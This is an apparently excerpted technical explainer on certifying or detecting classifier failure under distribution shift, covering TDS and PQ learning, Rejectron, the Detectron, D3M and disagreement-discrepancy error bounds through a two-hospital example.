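A false assumption can make the certificate wrong. Suppose A's software copies each patient's blood pressure into two columns, while B's columns hold readings from before and after treatment. The two columns are identical at A, so a halfspace that uses the wrong one still makes no mistakes there. The learner that counts patients near the boundary treats the absence of mistakes as proof that its boundary is almost exactly right, which is valid for Gaussian inputs but not for these. It may then find few uncertain patients at B and accept a classifier that misclassifies many patients there.

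Completeness also fails if the distribution of A's patients is far from Gaussian. The moment test compares B with the assumed Gaussian, so it rejects B even when B's patients are exactly like A's.

Preprocessing helps a little. B can freely rescale the measurements and remove their correlations, because both steps turn halfspaces into other halfspaces. Taking logarithms, or replacing each value by its rank, can make individual columns look Gaussian, though no transformation can do this for yes-or-no answers. The columns together may still be far from Gaussian, and a linear rule is then linear in the transformed values, not the original measurements.

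A more principled fix is testable learning, in which a tester checks A's records for the properties that the proof uses. For halfspaces through the average patient, Klivans and colleagues point out that existing testers could replace the assumption about A. The combined learner would accept whenever A's inputs are isotropic and strongly log-concave (a stricter version of log-concave) and B's are isotropic and log-concave, but they left the formal statement to later work. If A's records lack the properties, the tester rejects, which protects B from a false certificate but doesn't give B a usable classifier.

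*Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) compares two populations without a named distribution, using only a chosen class of yes-or-no rules. The "fooling distance" is the largest difference, over all rules in the class, between the share of one population that a rule flags and the share of the other. In the paper's medical example, the question is whether any small decision tree picks out a group that is over-represented among patients with a disease. The number of records needed is of order v/ε², where v is the VC dimension of the class. For halfspaces on 20 measurements, v is 21, so at ε = 10% the number needed is 2,100 times an unstated constant.

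Stavropoulos proved that such a tester and an ordinary noise-tolerant learner are enough to build a TDS learner, so the number of records needn't be the obstacle. The search is harder, because halfspaces can split 2,000 patients with 20 measurements each in about 10^48 ways. The fast methods that avoid this search again assume well-behaved inputs.

### Why the learners need some assumption

The equivalence of TDS and PQ learning makes it unlikely that a cleverer learner could manage without any assumption about A. Klivans and colleagues proved it in May 2026 by converting any TDS learner that works for every training distribution into a PQ learner, as follows:

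1. Run the TDS learner on records from A and B. If it accepts, use its classifier for everyone.
2. If it rejects, its verdict distinguishes B's records from A's. Suppose the learner uses m unlabelled records. Start with m records from A, on which it nearly always accepts, and swap them one at a time for records from B. The acceptance rate falls by a fixed amount over the m swaps, so at least one swap causes 1/m of the fall.
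3. Hold all the other records fixed at that swap and vary the single record. The verdict is now a test of one patient, slightly better than a coin toss at telling which hospital the patient came from.
4. Use the test to sort patients into groups, and run the learner again inside each group.

The sorting stops for a group when the learner accepts it or when nearly all its patients come from one hospital. If the learner accepted the group, the PQ learner uses that group's classifier. If nearly all the patients are from B, it abstains, which adds few abstentions at A. If nearly all are from A, it can predict anything, because mistakes there affect few of B's patients. The error rate at B and the abstention rate at A are both on the order of ε.

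This is a tool for proofs. With 12,000 records per run and ε = 5%, the sorting would have hundreds of millions of levels.

The assumption about A matters because the conversion sorts A's population into irregular pieces. A learner that needs Gaussian inputs has no guarantee on such pieces, so the result does not affect the efficient learners. Weaker properties do carry over to the pieces. For example, if none of A's patients lies near the true boundary, the same is true of every piece. Assuming such a gap, called a margin, therefore does not remove the difficulty.

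Earlier work had already linked PQ learning to well-known hard problems. Because of that link, a polynomial-time TDS learner for halfspaces with error ε, for arbitrary training inputs, would also learn intersections of roughly 1/ε halfspaces from clean labels on any distribution. As of May 2026, nobody knew whether intersections of even two halfspaces could be learned this way in polynomial time. A polynomial-time TDS learner for conjunctions, such as "diabetic and over 60 and a smoker", would likewise solve the long-standing problem of learning DNF formulas. These links are strong evidence, but not proof, that no such learner exists. They also concern how running time grows with the number of measurements, so they don't rule out a practical method for 20 measurements.

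Klivans and colleagues found one way round the barrier, which is to let the learner ask questions. Before it sees anything from B, the learner may request the correct label of any patient it invents. For halfspaces it then works in rounds:

1. Invent random Gaussian patients, ask for their labels, and average each patient's measurements multiplied by the label. This average lies close to the true direction.
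2. Answer only for patients so far from the fitted boundary that the remaining error in direction cannot change their label.
3. Transform the patients who are still unanswered so that a fair share of them lie far from the boundary, and repeat.

With high probability, every answer the resulting classifier gives is correct, whatever B's population looks like. The running time is polynomial. But hospital B can't use the method, because nobody can observe whether an invented patient has a complication within a year. The method suits problems where a simulator or a slow reference program can label any input, and where the true rule is a halfspace. The invented inputs may also have to be very far from realistic ones. The number of questions is also very large. For 20 measurements, ε = 5% and δ = 5%, the published constants give about 48 million questions per round and up to 310 rounds.

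### A rule that works at both hospitals

Every guarantee for noisy labels contains the joint error λ, and we can sometimes use A's labels to show that λ is too large. If the best halfspace for A errs on 12% of A's patients, then every halfspace errs on at least 12% of them, so λ is at least 12%. We can't get an upper bound on λ from A's records and B's unlabelled ones.

Missing values can raise λ. Suppose doctors at hospital A order a lactate test only for patients who look very ill, while those at B order it for everyone. The presence of a lactate value then indicates that a doctor was worried at A, but not at B. Patients with identical records therefore have different risks at the two hospitals, so no single rule is right at both. Only someone who knows how each hospital orders its tests would suspect this.

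A richer class can lower λ because it contains more rules that might fit both hospitals, but it also needs higher-degree polynomials. For an intersection of k halfspaces, the exponent in the running time of the known single-verdict learner grows like k⁶, so moving from one halfspace to two could multiply that exponent by 64.

### What noisy labels leave of the guarantee

If B is identical to A, λ is 2·opt, so the usual bound of λ + opt + ε is 3·opt + ε. Ordinary learning without shift achieves opt + ε, so allowing for a shift weakens the guarantee on B by 2·opt even when there is none.

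For clinical outcomes, this can make the guarantee too weak to be useful. Suppose one patient in ten has the complication, and the best halfspace errs on 8% of patients. With ε = 5%, the certificate guarantees an error of at most 29% at B. If B's complication rate is also 10%, predicting no complication for every patient gives an error of only 10%.

In November 2026, Stavropoulos removed opt from the bound by using a stricter target called shift multiaccuracy. For a classifier h and each rule f in the class, we subtract f's error rate at A from the rate at which h and f disagree on B's patients. The largest of these differences is h's shift multiaccuracy error. It uses no labels from B.

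If that error is at most ε, h's error at B is at most λ + ε. The proof is similar to that of the classical bound. If f is the rule that achieves λ, then h and f disagree on at most a fraction err(f; A) + ε of cases at B. Adding f's own error at B, err(f; B), gives λ + ε. Without shift, the bound is 2·opt + ε, which is 21% in the example instead of 29%.

The improvement is also the best possible for a given h. Stavropoulos shows that the shift multiaccuracy error equals the most that h's error at B could exceed λ across all possible labellings of B's patients, so no smaller bound would hold for every labelling.

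Reaching the new standard changes only the training, and the Chow test is still run on B as before. Training now aims for a classifier that disagrees with each rule f at most slightly more often than the labels do, rather than one with the lowest error at A. This requires repeated calls to an ordinary noise-tolerant learner, which multiplies the number of records needed by about 1/ε², or 100 at ε = 10%, ignoring logarithms. The classifier may also have to be random, so two patients with identical measurements could get different predictions. Standard techniques remove the randomness if no single combination of measurements is common, but with only a few yes-or-no measurements, some combinations will be.

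The stricter standard made a new lower bound possible. For halfspaces on Gaussian inputs, any learner that meets the standard by working from approximate averages of the data, as nearly all practical methods do, needs time d^Ω(1/ε), where Ω hides a constant factor in the exponent. The best known algorithm takes d^Õ(1/ε²). The lower bound follows from a conversion in the other direction, which turns a multiaccurate classifier with error ε into an ordinary noise-tolerant learner with excess error of order √ε. Learning halfspaces with excess error α requires an exponent of order 1/α², so setting α = √ε gives an exponent of order 1/ε.

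This argument does not apply to the older, weaker standard. Without shift, polynomial-time algorithms can learn Gaussian halfspaces with error within any constant factor greater than 1 of opt. A guarantee of 3·opt might therefore allow much faster learners than those known. The only known lower bound for that standard has an exponent of about log(1/ε).

### Harmless differences

Since completeness covers only identical populations, the verdict on a real hospital depends on how small a difference the test can detect.

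A simple degree-2 moment test on B's 2,000 records checks 230 averages. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%, it allows each average to deviate by up to about 3.7 standard errors. For mean age, the standard error is 1/√2,000, or 0.022 standard deviations, so the limit is 0.08 standard deviations, or 1.2 years if the standard deviation of age is 15 years. A true difference of that size leads to rejection about half the time, even if age has no bearing on the complication. With 20,000 records the limit would fall to 0.4 years, so the test would be more likely to reject even though the classifier is no worse.

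The proofs use even stricter thresholds. Goel and colleagues note that a degree-k moment test can reject a population whose total variation distance from the training distribution is only ε/d^O(k).

With noisy labels, the learner with tolerance θ has an error bound of a constant times λ, plus 2θ + ε. For two Gaussian populations whose means differ by μ standard deviations in one feature, the distance is 2Φ(μ/2) − 1, where Φ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function. If mean age differs by 0.1 standard deviations, or 1.5 years, the distance is 4%. Setting θ to 4% to tolerate this shift adds 8 percentage points to the error bound.

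Small differences in many measurements can add up to a large added error. If all 20 measurements are uncorrelated and each mean differs by 0.1 standard deviations, the distance is 18% and the added error is 35 points. The guarantee for B would include these 35 points even if the classifier's real error had not changed, because the distance includes differences in all the measurements, whether or not they matter for classification.

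The tolerant learner also accepts, with high probability, any population in which no kind of patient is more than twice as common as at A, even if that population is far from A's. For example, if B treated only the older half of A's patients, the distance would be 50%, but the learner would still accept with high probability.

PQ learners offer a simple way to get tolerance. B counts the patients on whom the selector abstains, accepts if there are few enough, and treats each one as a possible mistake. Suppose the PQ learner's error and its abstention rate at A are both at most 5%. With θ = 4% and 2 percentage points allowed for sampling error, the error bound for the whole population is 16%.

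The universal learner for halfspaces whose boundary passes through the average patient does not help when mean age differs between A and B. It requires an isotropic target, so every measurement at B must have a mean of 0 on the scale set by A. Shifting B's measurements to meet this requirement would change which patients fall on which side of the boundary.

### Counting the averages

A polynomial of degree k in d measurements has C(d + k, k) terms, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A moment or Chow test computes an average for each term, including the constant term.

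| Measurements | Degree | Number of terms |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 231 |
| 20 | 4 | 10,626 |
| 100 | 4 | about 4.6 million |
| 784 (an image of 28 × 28 pixels) | 4 | about 16 billion |
| 20 | 100 | about 3 × 10²² |

For 20 measurements and degree 4, a laptop can compute all the averages in seconds. But the polynomial has 10,626 coefficients and A has only 10,000 patients, so the fitted classifier could match every one of A's labels by chance. With 784 measurements, storing the degree-4 terms for a single patient would take about 128 gigabytes.

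The last row of the table is for noisy halfspaces at ε = 10%, with an assumed degree of exactly 1/ε². At a billion averages a second, the test would take about a million years. The published results don't include the constants, so the true degree could be several times higher or lower.

A small example shows that for plain moment matching it cannot be much lower. In this example, a risk score is Gaussian at hospital A. At hospital B, two thirds of patients score exactly 0, one sixth score √3 and one sixth score −√3. At both hospitals the average score is 0, the average square is 1 and the average fourth power is 3, and all moments up to degree 5 agree. If the other measurements are Gaussian and unrelated to the score, a moment test of degree 4 on all 20 measurements finds no difference.

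The true rule could be "complication if the score is above −0.0001" or "complication if the score is above 0.0001". These rules differ on fewer than one in 10,000 of A's patients, so A's labels can hardly distinguish them, but they differ on two thirds of B's patients. Whatever a classifier predicts for those patients, it is wrong about at least a third of B's population under one of the two rules, even though the moment test has accepted that population. The Chow test would reject this particular population, because the classifier would flag one sixth or five sixths of its patients instead of half.

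Such populations also exist for higher degrees, with fewer patients on the boundary. One matches every Gaussian moment up to degree 73 and still has just over 20% of its patients on the boundary. A learner that relies on moments alone therefore cannot certify a 10% error for halfspaces unless it checks moments above degree 73. For 20 measurements, this requires computing about 10²⁰ averages.

### How many records the proofs require

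The general moment-matching theorem requires each of hospital B's moments to be within ε/(100·B²·d^(4k)) of its expected value, where the B in the formula is the largest coefficient in the sandwiching polynomials. If d = 20, k = 2, ε = 10% and that coefficient is only 1, each moment must be within about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its expected value. Hospital B's 2,000 records determine a mean to within about 0.02, and reaching the required accuracy would take about 6 × 10²⁶ records.

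Much of that number comes from the proof's crude bounds on each term, and a more careful analysis would show that far fewer records are enough. But simulation alone can't justify loosening the threshold. It can establish completeness by showing how often a looser test accepts Gaussian data, but it can't establish soundness, which has to hold for every possible population at B.

The least demanding learner for noisy labels is the polynomial-time one for halfspaces through the average patient. Klivans and colleagues require C·d⁴/(ε²δ) records from the target, where C is an unspecified large constant. With d = 20, ε = 10% and δ = 5%, that is 320 million times C.

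The theorem requires much less data when the labels are clean. If the true rule is exactly a halfspace through the average patient and A's inputs are Gaussian, it requires about 15,000 labelled records from A and 1,600 unlabelled ones from B, each multiplied by a constant. These are the only figures in this range that are close to the amount of data the hospitals have.

The constants can be calculated for this case. The band of uncertain patients depends only on A's records, so B has to estimate just one proportion. With 2,000 records, the true share of uncertain patients exceeds the observed share by more than 2.7 percentage points only 5% of the time. If 5% of B's sample is uncertain, the error at B is at most 7.7%, provided A has located the boundary precisely enough.

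The main limit is the number of labelled records from A. By the standard worst-case bound, a halfspace that makes no mistakes on 10,000 records has an error of at most 4.7%. The fitted boundary could then be up to 0.147 radians from the true one, which would leave about 47% of A-like patients uncertain. Reducing that to 5% would require an angle of 0.014 radians, which would take about 137,000 clean labelled records. An actual fit to 10,000 records would usually be far better than this bound, but the certificate has to be based on the worst case.

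The constant in the fooling-distance test matters just as much. The test's formula gives 2,100 records before the constant is applied. The classical discrepancy bound has a similar form but states its constants, and it requires about a million records from each hospital for the same accuracy of 10 points. A sample size estimated from "order v/ε²" alone can therefore be off by a factor of several hundred.

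### Problems small enough to certify

Learning simple rules on a few yes-or-no measurements is feasible and requires no assumption about the distribution. B could turn each of the 20 measurements into a yes-or-no question with a cut-off chosen in advance, such as "over 60?", and use the class of decision trees that reach a label after at most three questions. This class contains at most 20⁷ × 2⁸, or about 3 × 10¹¹, trees.

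B can then compute the localized discrepancy of A's classifier directly by finding the tree that disagrees with the classifier most often at B relative to A. The best choice in one branch does not affect the other branches, so a computer has to try only about 32,000 splits, which takes seconds. As with the Chow test, the classifier can be of any kind and can use the original measurements.

Because the class is finite, the sampling error has an explicit bound. If A holds back 5,000 labelled records from training and B uses its 2,000, sampling adds at most about 14 percentage points to the measured discrepancy, with 95% confidence. With 20,000 records from each hospital, the bound falls to 5.5 points.

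Suppose the classifier errs on 5% of A's patients, the measured discrepancy is 3%, and B's clinicians believe that λ for these trees is no more than 12%. Ignoring the small uncertainty in the 5%, the error at B is at most 34% with the smaller samples and 25.5% with the larger ones. With the larger samples, λ is the largest term in the bound. Trees that ask only three questions may predict the complication poorly at both hospitals, and more records will not change that. Allowing a fourth question could lower λ, but the class would grow to about 2 × 10²⁴ trees, and the sampling term for the smaller samples would rise from 14 to about 20 points.

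The known impossibility results are also weak for problems of this size. Klivans and colleagues proved that monotone rules require at least 2^(0.04d) records when d is large enough. The formula gives about a million records at d = 500 and fewer than two at d = 20.

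## Testing for harmful shift with classifiers trained to disagree

A computer can search all decision trees with three questions to find the one that disagrees most with A's classifier at hospital B relative to A. Neural networks and large tree ensembles can't be searched exhaustively, but ordinary training can still find ones that disagree a lot. Researchers at the University of Toronto used this idea to build working tests. They started from Rejectron, the PQ learner that Goldwasser and colleagues published in 2020, but had to give up most of its guarantee.

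### Rejectron

Suppose two classifiers both fit all of A's records but make different predictions for a patient at B. A's records cannot show which of them is right, so the safe course is to abstain. Rejectron applies this reasoning repeatedly:

1. Fit a classifier h to A's labelled records.
2. Find a classifier c in the class that agrees with h on all of A's records and disagrees with h on as many of B's remaining records as possible.
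3. If c disagrees with h on at most a share ε of B's records, stop.
4. Otherwise abstain on every patient for whom c and h differ, and return to step 2.

*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) calls a classifier like c a critic. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of B's records, so at ε = 5% there are fewer than 20 rounds.

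The error guarantee follows from the stopping rule. Suppose the labels are clean and the true rule is in the class. Then the true rule agrees with h on all of A's records, so it is a possible critic. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of B's records, the true rule would disagree with h on those records, and the search would not have stopped.

Step 2 reduces to an ordinary training problem. With n records from each hospital, the algorithm copies each of A's records n + 1 times with h's label and adds each of B's remaining records once with the opposite label. It then fits the classifier that makes the fewest errors on this data set. Disagreeing with h on one of A's records adds n + 1 errors, more than a critic could avoid by disagreeing on all of B's, so the critic always matches h on A's records. With 10,000 records from each hospital, the data set has about 100 million rows.

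Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate at B is at most 2ε* and the abstention rate at A is at most ε*, where

ε* = √(8v ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

v is again the VC dimension, the largest number of points that rules in the class can label in every possible way. Unlike the efficient learners described earlier, Rejectron needs no assumption about A's distribution. But for halfspaces on 20 measurements, with n = 2,000 and δ = 5%, ε* is 86%, so the error bound is above 100%. Guaranteeing an error of 10% and an abstention rate of 5% would require nearly a million records from each hospital.

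A better algorithm could improve the constants but not the rate. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed classes for which any learner's error and abstention rates add up to at least the order of √(v/n), even with unlimited unlabelled records from B. Halving this sum therefore takes about four times as many records, compared with twice as many to halve the error without shift, where it falls like v/n.

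The guarantee also depends on an exact error minimiser. If the search in step 2 misses the worst critic, Rejectron can stop while h is still wrong on many of B's patients. Training a neural network is not guaranteed to find the minimum.

The paper's experiments, on images of handwritten letters, used a much simpler method that avoided this difficulty. The training set had 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters. Each of two target sets had 48,000 images, half of them ordinary lower-case letters. The rest were upper-case letters in the first set and nearly identical copies of a few images that the classifier got wrong in the second.

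The researchers ran a single-round variant of URejectron that ignores the labels. This variant is just a classifier that separates training images from target images and abstains on those that look like target images. At a suitable cut-off, it made few errors on both target sets and rarely abstained on training-like letters. SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to abstain without seeing any target images, had an error rate of 0.8% on the set with upper-case letters and 77% on the set with copies. The comparison is good evidence for using unlabelled target data, but not for using critics, because the simplified method did not train any.

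### From an error bound to an alarm

In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) turned Rejectron into a practical test called the Detectron. They identified three obstacles: Rejectron handles only two classes, its artificial data set grows with the square of the number of records, and it has no protection against overfitting, which they considered the most serious. A neural network can memorise reversed labels for 50 patients while still fitting A's records, so it can disagree with the deployed classifier on almost any small sample, including one from A.

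To handle more than two classes, they introduced a disagreement loss. If the deployed classifier predicts class y for a patient, and the critic gives each class c a probability g_c, the loss is the average of −log g_c over all classes except y. It is smallest when the critic gives y zero probability and every other class the same probability. With two classes, minimising it is the same as training the critic on the reversed label. Marchant and colleagues have since proved that minimising this loss can fail to find the critic that disagrees most with the deployed classifier, even with unlimited data.

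Instead of the millions of copies, training uses a small weight of 1/(m + 1) on the disagreement loss for each of the m target records, so disagreeing on all m is worth slightly less than agreeing on one training record. This reasoning applies to counts of agreements and disagreements, but training minimises smooth losses, so a critic may still lose some accuracy at A. Training therefore stops if accuracy on held-out training data falls by more than five percentage points.

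To correct for overfitting, the test compares B with A. It trains up to five critics in sequence, each using only the target records on which every earlier critic agreed with the classifier, and calculates the share of records on which at least one critic disagreed. It then repeats the procedure on 100 random samples of the same size from A's held-out records. If B's share is above the 95th percentile of A's shares, the Detectron raises an alarm. A second version averages the predictions of the classifier and its critics, then compares the entropy, or uncertainty, of these averages at the two hospitals.

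| Rejectron | Detectron | What the change gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Exact search for the worst critic | Ordinary training with an early stop | Assurance that no critic disagrees more |
| Continues until no critic disagrees on more than a share ε | Trains at most five critics | A limit on the remaining disagreement |
| Abstains on individual patients | Raises one alarm for the whole sample | Separate decisions for each patient |
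| Bounds the error at B | Bounds the rate of false alarms | Any bound on the error at B |

The last row shows the difference between certifying accuracy and detecting shift. In the terms used for TDS learning, the Detectron has a form of completeness, because it raises no alarm about 95% of the time when B's inputs are distributed like A's. It has no soundness, because the absence of an alarm doesn't bound the classifier's error. The classifier may work at B, or the test may have been too weak to detect the problem.

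An alarm does not establish that accuracy has fallen either. Ginsberg and colleagues define a covariate shift as harmful if there is a set of classifiers that are all accurate on the training distribution but disagree with one another more often on the target distribution. Such a shift creates a risk of error, but the deployed classifier may still be right about the patients at B whose labels A's records leave undetermined.

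### How often the Detectron finds a shift

Ginsberg and colleagues tested the Detectron on three shifts that lower accuracy:

- CIFAR-10.1 is a new collection of small photographs that imitates CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten classes. The classifier's accuracy fell from 87% on the original photographs to 77% on the new ones.
- Camelyon17 contains images of lymph-node tissue, some with cancer. A classifier that learned from three hospitals had an accuracy of 93% on their images and 81% on those of another hospital.
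- UCI Heart Disease has nine measurements per patient in the version they used. The training patients came from Cleveland and Hungary, the target patients from Switzerland and Long Beach. The AUROC, the probability that a random patient with the disease gets a higher score than a random patient without it, fell from 0.88 to 0.70.

For each shift and sample size, they drew 100 random target samples and counted how many raised an alarm, with the false-alarm rate set to 5%. The seven other methods included tests on the classifier's outputs, ensembles of independently trained networks, and a classifier trained to distinguish the two populations. The last row of the table gives the highest detection rate among these seven in each column.

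| Detection rate | CIFAR-10.1: 10 | 20 | 50 | Camelyon17: 10 | 20 | 50 | UCI Heart: 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron (disagreement) | 37% | 54% | 83% | 97% | 100% | 96% | 24% | 57% | 82% |
| Detectron (entropy) | 35% | 56% | 92% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 45% | 88% | 100% |
| Best other method | 33% | 52% | 74% | 42% | 62% | 89% | 15% | 51% | 98% |

With ten Camelyon17 images, the best other method detected the change of hospital less than half as often as the Detectron. The Detectron's lead on CIFAR-10.1 grows with the sample size, from 4 percentage points at ten images to 18 at 50, but it shrinks on the other two shifts. On the heart data, the classifier that separates the two populations caught up at about 40 patients, and several other methods did so at 100. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) uses the Detectron, citing its strength below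 100 samples and how little tuning it needs.

Hospital B has 2,000 records, so it does not need a test that works with ten. With that many records, almost any method will detect a difference between two hospitals, but B needs to know whether the difference matters. All three shifts in the experiments were harmful, and the only harmless samples came from the training distribution itself, so a test that raised an alarm at every change of population would have scored just as well. The experiments therefore don't show whether this test can tell a harmful shift from a harmless one.

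The test requires a moderate amount of computation. A full test trains up to 505 critics, and A can train the 500 used for calibration before B sends any data. The boosted trees for the heart data took less than five seconds to train, so at that speed all 505 critics would take at most about 42 minutes. Neural networks take longer, but each critic starts from the deployed model and needs little further training. With 100 CIFAR images, ten batches of training were enough to separate shifted samples from unshifted ones almost perfectly.

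### D3M: monitoring without the training records

The Detectron needs A's labelled records each time B runs a test, and hospital A may not be allowed to share them. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, removed this requirement with a method called D3M. They also designed it to stay silent when a shift leaves accuracy intact. It has three stages:

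1. Train. Hospital A trains a neural network whose last layer produces a distribution of possible scores for each patient. The average prediction serves as the deployed classifier.
2. Calibrate. A takes a sample of held-out patients and draws 5,000 random sets of labels for them from these distributions. It records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the classifier. It does this for 1,000 samples.
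3. Deploy. B repeats the calculation on its own patients and raises an alarm if the highest rate is above a chosen percentile of A's 1,000 rates.

B needs only the network and the list of rates and trains nothing, but D3M no longer searches for critics. It draws alternatives at random and keeps the one that disagrees most. Because it draws each patient's label separately, a set of labels may not match any single rule, and the highest disagreement rate mostly reflects the network's average uncertainty. If the network is confidently wrong about B's patients, D3M is unlikely to detect the problem.

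The proofs cover an idealised version of the test that searches all classifiers with low error at hospital A. They assume that both hospitals share the same labelling rule and that the classifier class contains it. The false-alarm rate stays close to the chosen level if no classifier with low error at A disagrees with the deployed one more often at B than at A. This condition is much stricter than requiring the deployed classifier to be equally accurate at both hospitals, because a classifier with low error at A can disagree with it more often at B by being wrong there.

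Nguyen and colleagues give a condition under which more disagreement would imply lower accuracy. Disagreement must rise by at least twice the sum of the total variation distance between the hospitals and the classifier's error at A. But no disagreement rate can rise by more than the total variation distance, so two different hospitals can never meet the condition. The theory therefore does not show that D3M ignores harmless shifts in general.

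Even the idealised version can miss a harmful shift if A's classifier is mediocre. Suppose the search includes every classifier with an error of up to 10% at A. Two such classifiers can disagree on as many as 20% of A's patients. Suppose also that the deployed classifier's error rises from 10% to 18% at B, and that no candidate disagrees with it on more than 18% of B's patients. The highest disagreement has then fallen from 20% to 18%, so the test detects the shift hardly more often than it raises false alarms. This failure is less likely if the classifier is more accurate at A, because the candidates can then disagree with it on fewer of A's patients.

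With 50 records, D3M's detection rate was 74% on CIFAR-10.1, 99% on Camelyon17 and 69% on the heart data, where the standard deviation between runs was 33 points. With 200 records, all three rates were at least 99%. The evaluation favored D3M in three ways. The researchers ran D3M at a false-alarm level of 10%, while the paper's figures for the other methods match those that Ginsberg and colleagues obtained at 5%. They also chose the settings that gave the highest detection rate on the shifted data, which B could not do without knowing that its population was harmfully shifted. Finally, they counted only runs whose false-alarm rate on held-out data was below 10%.

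The experiments on hospital records are more relevant to B. The data covered more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals, and the task was to use about 900 features to predict death within 14 days. In one experiment, the researchers trained the classifier on patients admitted before 2018 and applied it to each later half-year up to 2021. Its performance hardly changed, and D3M raised few false alarms compared with the other methods. In another, they trained the classifier on patients aged 18 to 52 and applied it to target samples with a growing share of patients over 85. Performance fell, and all the methods detected the shift.

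The age experiment is an easy case because 0.8% of the younger group died, compared with 7.8% of the older group. The time experiment is better evidence because D3M raised no alarm on a real change that did no harm. But it tests only one such change, and the researchers split the patients by date and age, not by hospital.

A newer paper from the same group, *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026), applies the idea to tabular foundation models, which take A's labelled records as input and predict B's labels without retraining. These models use the same weights for every task, so neither the Detectron nor D3M suits them. The paper's test, CALD, briefly retrains only the model's output stage. The retrained model must disagree with the original predictions on B's patients while still fitting some labelled patients from A. The test raises an alarm if the model continues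 to fit A's patients unusually well, because that means disagreeing at B was easy.

Of the methods the researchers compared on 14 datasets, CALD best balanced detecting harmful shifts with avoiding false alarms on harmless ones. Its theorem covers only very large shifts, and the main condition failed on all ten benchmarks where the researchers checked it. CALD's false-alarm guarantee is more reliable. If the settings are fixed in advance, the false-alarm rate with K calibration runs is at most the chosen level plus 1/(K + 1), or about 6% for a 5% test with 100 runs. The guarantee does not cover the paper's main results, because the researchers chose the learning rate using data they knew to be shifted.

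### Running the test at hospital B

Suppose A is allowed to share its records and B runs the Detectron. A's 10,000 records are divided into 6,000 for training, 2,000 for validation and 2,000 for calibration. In each of 100 runs, the test draws 50 calibration patients and trains critics to disagree with the classifier on them. The critics typically disagree on 15 of the 50, and they disagree on more than 21 in only five runs. The test then draws 50 of B's patients and trains critics with the same settings. These critics disagree on 29, which is more than 21, so the test raises an alarm.

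The alarm means that A's records constrain the predictions for B's patients less than those for A's own patients. Disagreement on 29 of B's 50 patients does not mean that the classifier's error rate is 58%, because the same procedure produced disagreement on 30% of A's patients, although the classifier might be wrong about only 8% of them. B should obtain labels for some of its patients before using the classifier.

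If the critics had disagreed on only 18 patients, the value of that result would depend on the test's power. Suppose B initially thinks it equally likely that its population matches A's or that it has a harmful shift as hard to detect as CIFAR-10.1. With 50 records, the Detectron misses such a shift 17% of the time, so a test that raises no alarm lowers the probability of harm from 50% to about 15%. With ten records, it misses 63% of the time, and the probability of harm is still about 40%. B can't calculate the actual probability because it doesn't know which benchmark its own shift resembles.

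B also should not split its 2,000 records into 40 samples of 50 and investigate whenever one of them raises an alarm. At a 5% false-alarm rate, about two of the 40 samples would raise an alarm even if the hospitals were identical. B should set the sample size and the number of tests beforehand.

The test can also fail if training continues for too long, because the critics memorise their samples and disagree on nearly everyone at both hospitals. The alarm threshold is then close to 100%, and no sample from B can exceed it. Someone who sees only the verdict will take the lack of an alarm as reassurance, but the problem is obvious from the calibration rates. Ginsberg and colleagues suggest stopping training when critics disagree on about half of the unshifted sample.

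The test can also fail to raise an alarm because the model class is too narrow, and this is harder to spot. Suppose both very low and very high blood pressure raise the risk of the complication, but hardly any of A's patients have low blood pressure. A linear rule can then fit A well, but every linear rule that does so gives patients with low blood pressure a low risk, so no linear critic disagrees about them. If B has many such patients, the classifier will fail on them without an alarm. Ginsberg and colleagues argue that overly simple models can usually be detected by their poor accuracy on held-out training data, but in this example accuracy at A would be high. B could repeat the test using boosted trees for both the classifier and the critics. If only that version raised an alarm, it would suggest that the linear class is too narrow to show real uncertainty, although very flexible critics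 can also disagree about patients only slightly unlike A's.

Finally, the test can detect a real shift that does no harm. Ginsberg (2023), in *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models*, gives the example of handwritten digits with blacked-out corners. A direct comparison of the images would detect the change, but a classifier that ignores the corners stays almost perfectly accurate. Critics trained in the same way as the classifier should ignore the corners too, which is the main reason to prefer them to a direct comparison. However, critics may still disagree with the classifier about patients for whom it is right, and the test can then raise an alarm over a harmless shift. B cannot distinguish such an alarm from a justified one using unlabelled records alone, so it would discover the mistake only by checking the classifier's predictions against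 its own labels.

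## Bounding the error from unlabelled data

An alarm from the Detectron does not measure the classifier's error rate at hospital B. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) uses critics to obtain an upper bound on that error. Its method, DIS², needs the trained classifier, labelled records from hospital A and unlabelled records from hospital B.

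### From disagreement to a bound

The disagreement discrepancy Δ(h, c) of two classifiers h and c is the rate at which they disagree at B minus the rate at which they disagree at A. Now replace c with the true labelling rule, y*. Disagreeing with the truth is the same as making an error, so Δ(h, y*) is err(h; B) − err(h; A), and therefore

err(h; B) = err(h; A) + Δ(h, y*).

This identity holds for any classifier, as long as one rule gives the correct labels at both hospitals. If h misclassifies 8% of A's patients and 15% of B's, its discrepancy with the truth is 7 percentage points. B cannot calculate this because it does not know y*.

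DIS² uses a trained critic c in place of the truth and assumes that Δ(h, y*) ≤ Δ(h, c). In other words, the truth must do the classifier no more harm than the critic does. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that this is reasonable because nobody chose the true labels to make this classifier fail, whereas the critic's training has exactly that aim. The truth itself need not be one of the possible critics. The method works as follows:

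1. Freeze A's neural network and attach a new linear layer, which serves as the critic. Its inputs are either the network's internal features or its logits, the raw scores (one per class) from which the network picks a label.
2. Train the critic to agree with the network on A's records and disagree with it on B's.
3. Repeat from several random starts and keep the critic with the largest discrepancy.
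4. On held-out records, measure the network's error at A and the critic's discrepancy. Add the two, plus a margin for sampling error.

With n_A and n_B held-out records and a permitted failure probability δ, the margin is

√((n_A + 4n_B) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_A n_B)).

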